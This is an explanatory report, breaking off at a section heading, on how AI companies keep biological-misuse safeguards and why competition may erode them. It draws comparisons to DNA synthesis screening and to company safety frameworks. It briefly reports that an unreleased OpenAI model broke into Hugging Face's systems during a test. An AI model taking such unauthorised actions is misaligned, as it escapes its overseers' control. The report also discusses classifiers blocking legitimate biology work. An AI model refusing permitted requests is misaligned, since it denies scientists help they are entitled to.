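# Voluntary standards and third-party evaluation for keeping AI biosecurity safeguards in place across companies

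## Why companies might weaken biological safeguards, and what could stop them

Biosecurity safeguards are measures AI companies use to keep their models from helping someone cause biological harm, especially by turning a virus, bacterium or toxin into a weapon. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because the knowledge that helps a scientist develop a vaccine can also help someone start an outbreak. Each company largely decides for itself how strong its safeguards should be. Strong safeguards cost money and turn away legitimate users, who can go to a competitor with weaker ones. Voluntary standards and third-party evaluation (testing by a body outside the company that made the model) are attempts to hold companies to a common level without waiting for a law. Their success depends largely on how much a company gains by falling below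 that level and how much it loses if it is caught.

### The safeguards and what they cost

Developers start by training the model itself to refuse questions about making weapons. In this refusal training, they show it examples of requests it should decline, or have people rank its answers and train it towards the preferred ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists refusal training among the model-level safeguards in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), with the caveat that the training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying ability in place.

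Companies therefore add system-level safeguards around the model, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and step in when they detect a dangerous subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how this works for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's frontier models. When the classifier steps in, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability and answers instead. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests, "dual-use" requests that could serve good or bad ends, and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very probably harmless.

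Account monitoring uses staff and automated systems to look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests over a longer period, and they can close the account. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that between December and August it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Some scientists do such work for defensible reasons, and Anthropic conceded that intent is hard to establish.

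Companies can pair this blocking with trusted access, in which they check who a user is and give vetted biologists a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes one such programme, which the company is setting up with the US government because its Fable models still block professional biology and drug development.

Each of these measures has drawbacks. Running a classifier on every request takes additional computing and slows responses. The Frontier Model Forum lists the delay as a drawback but doesn't quantify the delay or the computing. Identity checks add friction, raise privacy concerns and shut out people who cannot prove who they are. Good classifiers also take time to build. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. The company instead launched the model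 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and then refined the classifier. By August 2026, a retrained version had cut biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

So Anthropic avoided most of the delay by accepting many false refusals, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake. False refusals also have a commercial cost. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick gave several models one routine question about a laboratory method for removing human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, answered it, and the comparison cost less than five dollars.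 Quick, who had written the question, graded the two best answers at 85 percent, and both came from open-weight models at their highest effort setting. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 75 percent, the same as the best open-weight model at the effort setting Opus 5 used. Constantinides and Quick advise biologists to keep a backup model for questions Claude refuses.

This evidence comes from one question with one grader, and it cannot show how many customers leave. The other evidence is no stronger. Interviews for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, suggest that safeguards often restrict benevolent use. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher whose university cannot afford an institutional account wrote that the restrictions were forcing a switch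 to other services. It is fairly clear that companies face commercial pressure to weaken safeguards, but not how much revenue is at stake.

### A two-company example

When customers can switch companies, one company's choice of safeguards also affects its rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while the three worked at OpenAI, describes how this can lead to a race to the bottom. A company that spends less on safety moves faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everybody else's. Its rivals then have a reason to cut their own safety spending. In the end the companies hold about the same positions as if nobody had cut anything, but their systems are riskier. The paper classes this as a collective action problem, in which all would do better if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting.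 A price war has the same structure but benefits the public, whereas the public bears part of the loss from a race to the bottom on safety.

Their paper is mostly about speed of development. Companies that weaken biological safeguards more often stand to gain customers than a head start, but they can fall into the same trap. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep their safeguards or drop them. The table shows what each earns in a period under each combination of choices. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any company's earnings.

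| | B keeps safeguards | B drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 12 |
| **A drops safeguards** | A earns 12, B earns 7 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If company B keeps its safeguards, company A earns 10 by keeping its own and 12 by dropping them. If B drops its safeguards, A earns 7 by keeping its own and 8 by dropping them. A earns more by dropping its safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop their safeguards and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

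Trust alone would not give company A a reason to keep its safeguards in this example. Suppose A believes that B will keep its safeguards with probability q. A then gets an average of 7 + 3q if it keeps its own and 8 + 4q if it drops them. Dropping them is better for A by 1 + q, so A gains more from it the more it trusts B. Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to changes in A's numbers in the table: raising the 10 or the 7, which A gets for keeping its safeguards, or lowering the 12 or the 8, which it gets for dropping them. At least one of these numbers has to change before keeping safeguards becomes A's better choice.

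### What a pledge, a penalty and repeated play change

A pledge alone changes none of these numbers. If A and B both announce that they will keep their safeguards, each still compares 12 with 10 and 8 with 7. Peter Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives an example from a related field. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in 2025, citing competition among its reasons. Wildeford still defends pledges as a first step, because journalists, customers and governments can hold a broken public promise against a company. That defence assumes that somebody is watching and that the embarrassment hurts the company.

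Both conditions can be added to the example. Let p be the probability that somebody detects a breach, and F what the company then loses in fines, contracts or reputation. Against a rival that keeps its safeguards, a company now earns 12 − pF on average by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them, so keeping them is more profitable once pF exceeds 2. If half of all breaches are detected (p = 0.5), F must exceed 4. If only one in ten is detected, F must exceed 20, which is twice what an honest company earns in the period. Because p and F are multiplied, neither excellent testing without consequences nor a huge fine for a breach that nobody can find would deter a company in this example.

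With a half-strength penalty (pF = 1.5), a company that drops its safeguards earns 10.5 if its rival keeps them and 6.5 if its rival also drops them. Each company then does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the likely result is that one keeps its safeguards and the other drops them. For biological risk, that may be little better than both dropping them, since a person looking for help needs only one model that will provide it.

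*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a later formal study, reaches a similar conclusion about penalties. It models developers who race for a large prize over many rounds. Safe work costs extra and is slower than unsafe work, which risks a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has gained. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the model produces a dilemma whenever the probability of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. In that range, all developers would do better if everyone worked safely, but they copy whoever is most successful, so unsafe work spreads.

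Developers in the model can then sign a mutual commitment, under which a signatory who works unsafely is slowed down as punishment. Signing is voluntary, and those who decline face no penalty. In part of the dilemma range, the strategy that came to dominate was to sign, work safely with other signatories, work unsafely against anyone who refused to sign, and punish cheats. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, some cheats survived, signing in order to exploit honest partners. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results, though a smaller penalty worked less well in the dilemma range. Two assumptions make these results more optimistic than the biological case warrants. Developers in the model always see who broke the commitment, and a disaster ruins the developer who took the risk, whereas a biological attack would mainly harm people outside the company.

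The effect of an audit also depends on which conduct it covers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applied a model of racing laboratories to a White House accord of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the accord leaves each laboratory's gain from speeding up unchanged. Gan holds safety effort fixed, so the result is not directly about safeguards, but an audit of safeguards could have a similar gap if it covered the public version of a model and left out the versions sold to large customers. Leading by example also has a limited effect in Gan's model, because when one laboratory alone slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

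Because companies compete repeatedly, the prospect of losing future earnings can deter them from dropping safeguards, partly replacing a fine. Suppose two companies each keep their safeguards as long as the other does, and both drop them for good after one breach. A company that drops its safeguards first gains 2 in that period (12 instead of 10) and loses 2 in every later one (8 instead of 10). Let δ be what a unit of next period's earnings is worth to the company today. The later losses are then worth 2δ/(1 − δ), which equals the gain of 2 when δ is one half, so keeping the safeguards pays if the company values next period's earnings at least half as much as this period's.

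That condition assumes that the rival sees the breach at once. If a breach stays hidden for k periods, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ ½. With a delay of two periods, δ must be at least 0.71, and with four it must be at least 0.84. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same tendency in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which uses a much richer model of two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to advance. The longer a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. Outside testing would therefore help even if it only shortened the delay and the tester could not punish anyone.

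Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a one-round game, because a company that expects to be far ahead soon has little reason to fear retaliation later. They also warn that companies may not be able to tell a breach from an honest change. For example, the 85 percent fall in blocked requests with Anthropic's August update could, from outside, mean that the classifier had become more accurate or weaker. A rival that mistook an improvement for a weakening might stop cooperating. Companies that are behind may also be the most tempted to stop cooperating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and that participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done.

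### When companies need only assurance

The argument so far assumes that dropping safeguards is profitable, and there are decent reasons to doubt that. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company bear much of the cost of its failures. AI companies face similar but weaker pressures. The people who run and staff those companies also care whether their products kill anyone, and the paper assumes that companies seek only profit in order to examine the worst case.

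Suppose that these forces reduce a company's payoff by 3 when it drops its safeguards while its rival keeps them. It then earns 9 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 it earns by keeping them. Suppose also that this penalty disappears when both drop. The law gives a reason to expect something like this. Wildeford notes that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies typically do, so a company stands out less if the whole industry has relaxed its safeguards. If its rival keeps, a company now earns 10 by keeping and 9 by dropping. If its rival drops, it earns 7 by keeping and 8 by dropping. Each company wants to do whatever the other does, so trusting its rival to keep safeguards gives it a reason to keep its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. If q is the probability that B keeps its safeguards, A earns 7 + 3q on average by keeping and 8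 + q by dropping, so A keeps its safeguards if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

In this version a pledge can matter without any penalty, because it may lift each company's confidence above one half. An outside test that confirms the rival's safeguards matters more. (If the cost of 3 fell on a company even when both dropped, dropping would earn 5 against 7, and neither would need any assurance at all.)

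In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which game the companies are in depends on the level of danger. A disaster in the model ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is stable, and lasting restraint is not if the firms start out even. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, which is the assurance case. When the danger is high, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the race towards artificial general intelligence looks like a prisoner's dilemma on the assumptions of those who support racing, but it disputes those assumptions. It argues that they overrate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

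Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked is some evidence for the friendlier view, since the company accepted a visible commercial cost it could have avoided. But liability and reputation are weakest as incentives where biological safeguards matter most, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, most victims of an attack would never have been customers, and the damage could exceed anything a company or its insurer could pay. Askell and colleagues raise all three problems for AI in general. How much harm a company could be liable for also depends on how much models help novices in a real laboratory. The strength of these incentives probably differs between companies. A large firm with a reputation to protect may need only assurance, while a newcomer trying to win customers faces incentives closer to those in the original table.

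### Pledge, standard, evaluation and audit

One usual remedy is a pledge, in which a company states what it will do, such as "we will keep strong safeguards against biological misuse". A pledge may make a rival more confident that the company will keep its safeguards, but this one leaves open what "strong" means, and so what would count as a breach.

A standard fills that gap by setting the same requirement for every company. It might set the minimum share of dangerous test requests that a model must block and the maximum share of harmless ones that it may block by mistake. These thresholds require an agreed way to score safeguards. Without a defined requirement, p has no clear meaning, because people cannot detect a breach that they cannot define. A standard alone does not show whether a given company meets it.

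Third-party evaluation supplies part of that information. An outside body sends test requests to a particular model with particular safeguards switched on and reports the result, which raises p for the version it tested. But the company can loosen a classifier a week later or exempt a large customer, and the result would then apply only to a version that few people still use.

An audit covers more than a test. The auditor compares a company's controls and conduct over a period with the stated standard, checking whether the classifier ran for all customers, who received exemptions and on what evidence, and whether staff followed up on alerts. This raises p for what happens between tests, but it requires giving outsiders extensive access to the business.

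Customers, insurers, courts or a government have to impose F, the loss that follows a bad result, because an evaluation or audit doesn't impose it. On this point, Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear operators' own body, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally judge the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the institute's agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions, and to the lack of such a regulator behind Responsible Care.

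## DNA synthesis screening: an older voluntary standard in biosecurity

Companies that make DNA to order faced a similar problem about two decades before AI companies did. A researcher sends a supplier a genetic sequence, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Most orders serve ordinary research, but a careless supplier could also send someone part of a dangerous virus. To reduce that risk, suppliers screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. AI has not made screening redundant, because a person with an AI-written research plan still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory to carry it out (Panjabi, 2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*).

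### How rival suppliers agreed on a protocol

No law required the first DNA suppliers to screen orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to a few companies in the early 2000s, including the American firm Blue Heron, which tried out new screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a small piece of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier. Epstein and colleagues think suppliers probably took the story as a warning that a real misuse would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gave each of them a stake in how well the others screened. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their practices and to lobby for rules they considered sensible before something went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed.

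A second group, made up of German firms, then drafted a code of conduct under which a human expert would look at the closest match for each order, which was expensive. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced an alternative that was cheaper and faster but would have caught less. Software alone would check orders against a preselected list of worrying sequences that the companies would keep updating. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two companies had withdrawn the plan by September. In November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol requires expert review.

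The episode looks like the start of a race to the bottom that the industry stopped without a regulator. But the industry had two unusual advantages. GeneArt and DNA2.0 had announced their plan openly, so experts could compare it with existing practice, and only a handful of companies mattered. A supplier that quietly told its reviewers to spend less time on each order would have been much harder to catch.

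### What members promise, and who stays outside

The IGSC protocol covers sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, refusal and reporting of orders, and regulatory compliance. According to Epstein and colleagues, members compare every order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and with larger public databases. When the software finds a worrying match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it or ask for further checks on the customer. Customers must give their institution, delivery address and contact details, and members check names against government lists. Since 2017, members have promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens and toxins only to laboratories that can show they do legitimate research. They keep screening records for eight years. The third version, from September 2024, also bars sales of regulated pathogen DNA to resellers unless they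 identify the final users.

The consortium's five founders made 80 percent of all synthesised genes in 2009, according to the trade magazine GEN. Membership had grown to 23 by 2022, and *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, still credits the consortium with most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Both shares exclude the shorter strands that many customers buy, which come from a wider range of suppliers, so the consortium's share of all DNA orders may well be lower.

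Smaller suppliers are the main gap in screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. A supplier's size is a better guide than its nationality to whether it takes part. China has no national screening policy, but two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the IGSC, whose standard is voluntary, and state that they screen.

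It is harder to establish how well members keep their promises. A supplier must show that it can screen before it joins, but the IGSC requires no retest afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance with US guidance was pervasive. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) called practice "highly uneven" and said there was no agreed way to verify a supplier's claims. Both may be right, since a company can have a screening system and run it badly. The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad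 and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). The present figures are presumably lower, but no public count seems to exist.

### Why screening costs more as DNA gets cheaper

A supplier that skips screening saves money on software and expert staff and can ship sooner. Beal and Alexanian add that some customers prefer suppliers who ask few questions. This is the same temptation as in the two-company example, but it grows over time because the price of DNA keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly constant, as *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* explained in 2017. Most of the screening cost comes from ambiguous orders, which a highly trained person has to judge.

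If a hypothetical order costs $100 to make and $5 to screen, screening is about 5 percent of the total. If the cost of making the DNA falls to $20 and screening still costs $5, its share rises to 20 percent, and a rival that skips it can undercut a supplier that screens by a much larger percentage. By 2024, *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reported that screeners found it increasingly difficult to compete on cost, and that rising wages were adding to the problem. None of these works measures how much business a supplier loses by screening, so the evidence on lost customers is about as limited as it is for AI companies.

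Suppliers do face some legal pressure to screen orders. In more than 50 countries they need screening to comply with export controls, and a US supplier that sends certain regulated sequences to an unauthorised customer is liable whether or not it screened the order. But these laws penalise particular shipments, so a company with poor screening may never hear from a regulator if no bad customer happens to order from it.

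### From advice to a condition of funding

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first screening guidance in October 2010. It was voluntary, and some in the industry complained that it recommended less than suppliers already did. A revision in October 2023, also voluntary, extended the guidance to more kinds of genetic material, to dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms, and to makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

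The US government had more influence through its research funding. In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that followed set practices. Because such a rule binds the buyer, it also covers orders from abroad. A rule that binds only domestic suppliers could push customers towards cheaper foreign ones.

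The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, which Molecular Assemblies put on its website, is a single paragraph saying that the company complies and will update the notice if that changes. Beal and Alexanian counted 19 organisations that had publicly attested. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write specifications and ways of assessing compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither had done so when President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025. A new order in May 2025 called for a revised framework with real enforcement, and suppliers then waited a year and a half for it.

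The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much firmer arrangement, in which suppliers to federally funded life scientists must send orders through a NIST-verified screening system, check their customers and keep records for eight years. NIST will also run adversarial tests of screening systems and suppliers. HHS will maintain a public list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy therefore raises both the chance of detecting violations and the penalties for them. The heaviest penalties fall on buyers, since a supplier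 that fails to meet the requirements would mainly lose its federally funded customers.

That access is valuable because the federal government funds about 75 percent of US life sciences research, according to an estimate cited by Mehta and Hopkins. But drug companies are among the largest buyers of DNA, and the policy doesn't cover private purchases, so suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. A later president can also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on available funds. According to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a *China Science Daily* report, Stanford biologist Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive in time.

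Closing the private gap would take a law. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the commerce committee. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would require suppliers to screen orders and customers and to undergo assessments with audits, and companies could be fined up to $750,000. Panjabi wrote on 9 October that the bill had not advanced since January. In November NTI was urging Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

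Several of the big suppliers, which are not the source of the delay, support a law for the whole market. Beal and Alexanian explain why: once a company has paid for good screening, enforcement turns that expense into an advantage over rivals that have not. Mehta and Hopkins worry about the same effect, warning that large firms can afford compliance costs that would put small ones out of business. In an open letter of June 2026, the heads of major AI companies also asked for mandatory screening, which would put the cost on another industry.

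International rules are looser. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, which *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* calls the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening, but countries do not have to follow it. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, with penalties of up to 5 percent of global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

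| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Members, by agreement | The IGSC, on entry only | In use; third version dates from 2024 |
| HHS guidance | Nobody | Nobody | 2023 version stands until the new funding policy supersedes parts of it |
| ISO 20688-2 | Nobody, unless a country or buyer adopts it | No required checker | Available since 2024 |
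| US funding policy | Federally funded life scientists and, through them, their suppliers | NIST | Phasing in; full force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Suppliers, including those with only private customers | Assessors and auditors | Not passed |

### What carries over to AI companies

A DNA order is a fixed string of letters, so the supplier can compare the whole order with a list of sequences of concern before shipping, and can hold it while an expert reviews it. An inspector can screen the same order again years later. Testers can give every supplier's software the same set of sequences and count the misses, and NIST has built a small set for this purpose with suppliers and developers of screening tools.

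AI developers have no comparable list of dangerous answers. Users can phrase the same question in many ways, the model words its reply differently each time, and the danger of a reply depends partly on what the user already knows. Users also expect replies within seconds, so experts can't review each doubtful case. Passing a fixed set of test questions is therefore weaker evidence that an AI safeguard works than passing a set of test sequences is for DNA screening.

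Even for DNA, experts cannot always tell which sequences are dangerous. When an IGSC working group classified a collection of sequences as harmless or potentially dangerous, its members agreed on 76.4 percent and disagreed on 5.1 percent. They thought the rest were too poorly studied to classify. Lists of dangerous sequences also become outdated. According to NTI, the makers of screening software had to work together to fix it after researchers showed that it missed some AI-designed sequences.

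Beal and Alexanian want a standard that labels disputed sequences as disputed and leaves them out of compliance tests. Otherwise a cautious supplier loses legitimate customers and a permissive one risks a fine over a judgement call, so both have reason to oppose enforcement. The same approach would suit AI companies, whose standard could score them only on requests that experts agree are dangerous or harmless. But such a standard would not push companies to handle disputed requests better, and many false refusals probably occur on those requests.

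The costs also differ. DNA suppliers' main screening expense is human judgement, which does not get cheaper as DNA does. AI companies rely mainly on automated classifiers, which should become cheaper to run as computing costs fall, so false refusals are likely to remain a larger commercial burden than running the classifiers. DNA suppliers already have each customer's delivery address and usually the name of an institution, whereas AI companies serve huge numbers of private individuals and would have to collect this information separately. No single funder supports AI customers the way the US government supports American biologists.

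Benchtop synthesisers are the nearest equivalent to open-weight models, because both let people work without the supplier seeing what they do. The November policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy leaves out the many machines already in laboratories. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because anyone who has downloaded one can copy it and alter its safeguards.

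Sentinel Bio wants policies and disclosures to leave a malicious buyer unsure which DNA suppliers might let an order through. A public list of approved suppliers helps honest buyers and rewards good screening, but it also helps malicious buyers narrow down where screening may be weak. Publishing a ranking of AI safeguards involves the same tradeoff, but the risk is greater because a user can switch models in minutes without giving a delivery address.

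## Company safety policies and what they say about rivals

Unlike the largest DNA suppliers, which agreed on one protocol, AI companies each promised to write their own safety policy. On 21 May 2024, sixteen developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish its policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy would set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and the safeguards that go with them. A company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the company's own thresholds.

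Each company chose its own thresholds, no outside body was responsible for judging the results, and a company that missed the deadline faced no penalty. Signatories also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in their risk assessments.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies before they signed the commitments, which therefore mattered more for the other signatories. A later edition lists four more signatories and twelve published policies. Of the remaining eight companies, IBM and Samsung had published documents on other aspects of AI governance. The other six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which both release open-weight models, had published no such documents when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

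### From a threshold to a safeguard

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the tools available at the time, every new chatbot would raise the baseline and make the next one look less dangerous.

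Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals don't obscure what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer study. If it has crossed the threshold, a second report describes the safeguards and how well they work, and the group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. For the higher "Critical" threshold, which applies to models that could help experts create new and highly dangerous threats, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

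Anthropic was the first to make serious use of such a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological and similar weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4, adding biology classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model. It had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for users. It classified the system as High in biology without definite evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document written to meet legal requirements, also describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company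 can't rule it out.

This caution got safeguards into place before anyone had a good measurement of how much the models helped novices. It also means the thresholds depend heavily on the company's judgement. A less careful company could adopt the same threshold, ask for firmer evidence that its model had crossed it, and release the model with weaker safeguards for another year. An outsider would have trouble showing that the company had broken its policy.

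Two close rivals tightened their safeguards within about two months of each other, which would fit the idea that companies mainly need assurance. But their models were also reaching similar levels of ability at the time, so each company might have acted regardless of the other.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers the possibility that another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

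- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the clause as a response to shifts in the field. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and other parts of the new framework.

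There is a reasonable case for the clause. A company losing customers to a careless rival may relax its safeguards whether or not its policy allows it, and it is better to do so openly and within limits. In the two-company example, the clause also serves as a warning to company B that if it drops its safeguards, company A may follow part of the way, so B can expect to win fewer customers. Others would also notice sooner because of the public acknowledgement.

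The trouble is that the first condition becomes easier to meet the worse the rival behaves. Suppose that a person looking for dangerous help tries one model from each company, and that each would provide it with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If A relaxes its safeguards until its own figure is 0.5, the chance rises to 0.55. Now suppose B has already dropped its safeguards and its model helps with probability 0.9. The chance is then 0.91 before A does anything, and the same relaxation by A raises it only to 0.95. (The numbers are invented, and they treat the two attempts as independent.)

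By that reasoning, A does little harm by weakening its safeguards after B does. But if B later restores its safeguards and A doesn't, the chance is 0.55 instead of 0.19, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards again. If several companies had such a clause, each could point to the same careless developer and conclude that weakening its own safeguards did little harm.

Under the third condition, OpenAI's safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's, which may be a low standard. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so if one reached High capability, almost any working classifier would meet the condition. The only remaining limit on OpenAI would be its own estimate of the overall risk.

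Another part of the framework, which has had less attention, also takes rivals into account. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must weigh, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models over the threshold and what the public knows about their safeguards. The three conditions for lowering the required level don't apply to this ordinary judgement. The wording would therefore let a rival's weak safeguards influence a release decision without an announcement, though OpenAI may not intend it as a loophole.

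Some critics doubt that the framework commits OpenAI to much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that it doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That title's conclusion is harsh, since OpenAI did add safeguards when it classified ChatGPT agent as High. But it is a defensible reading of the framework, which doesn't quantify "sufficiently minimize" and lets the company's leadership overrule its advisers.

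The clause still seems to be in force, though perhaps not for long. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It had found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in progress, for documenting the safety of training runs. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December.

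OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not replace the Preparedness Framework's clause on rivals either. It repeats the High biological threshold almost word for word, and it looks stricter because its section on when the company accepts a risk makes no exception for what rivals do. But OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

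Accounts also differ on who now carries out the policy. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

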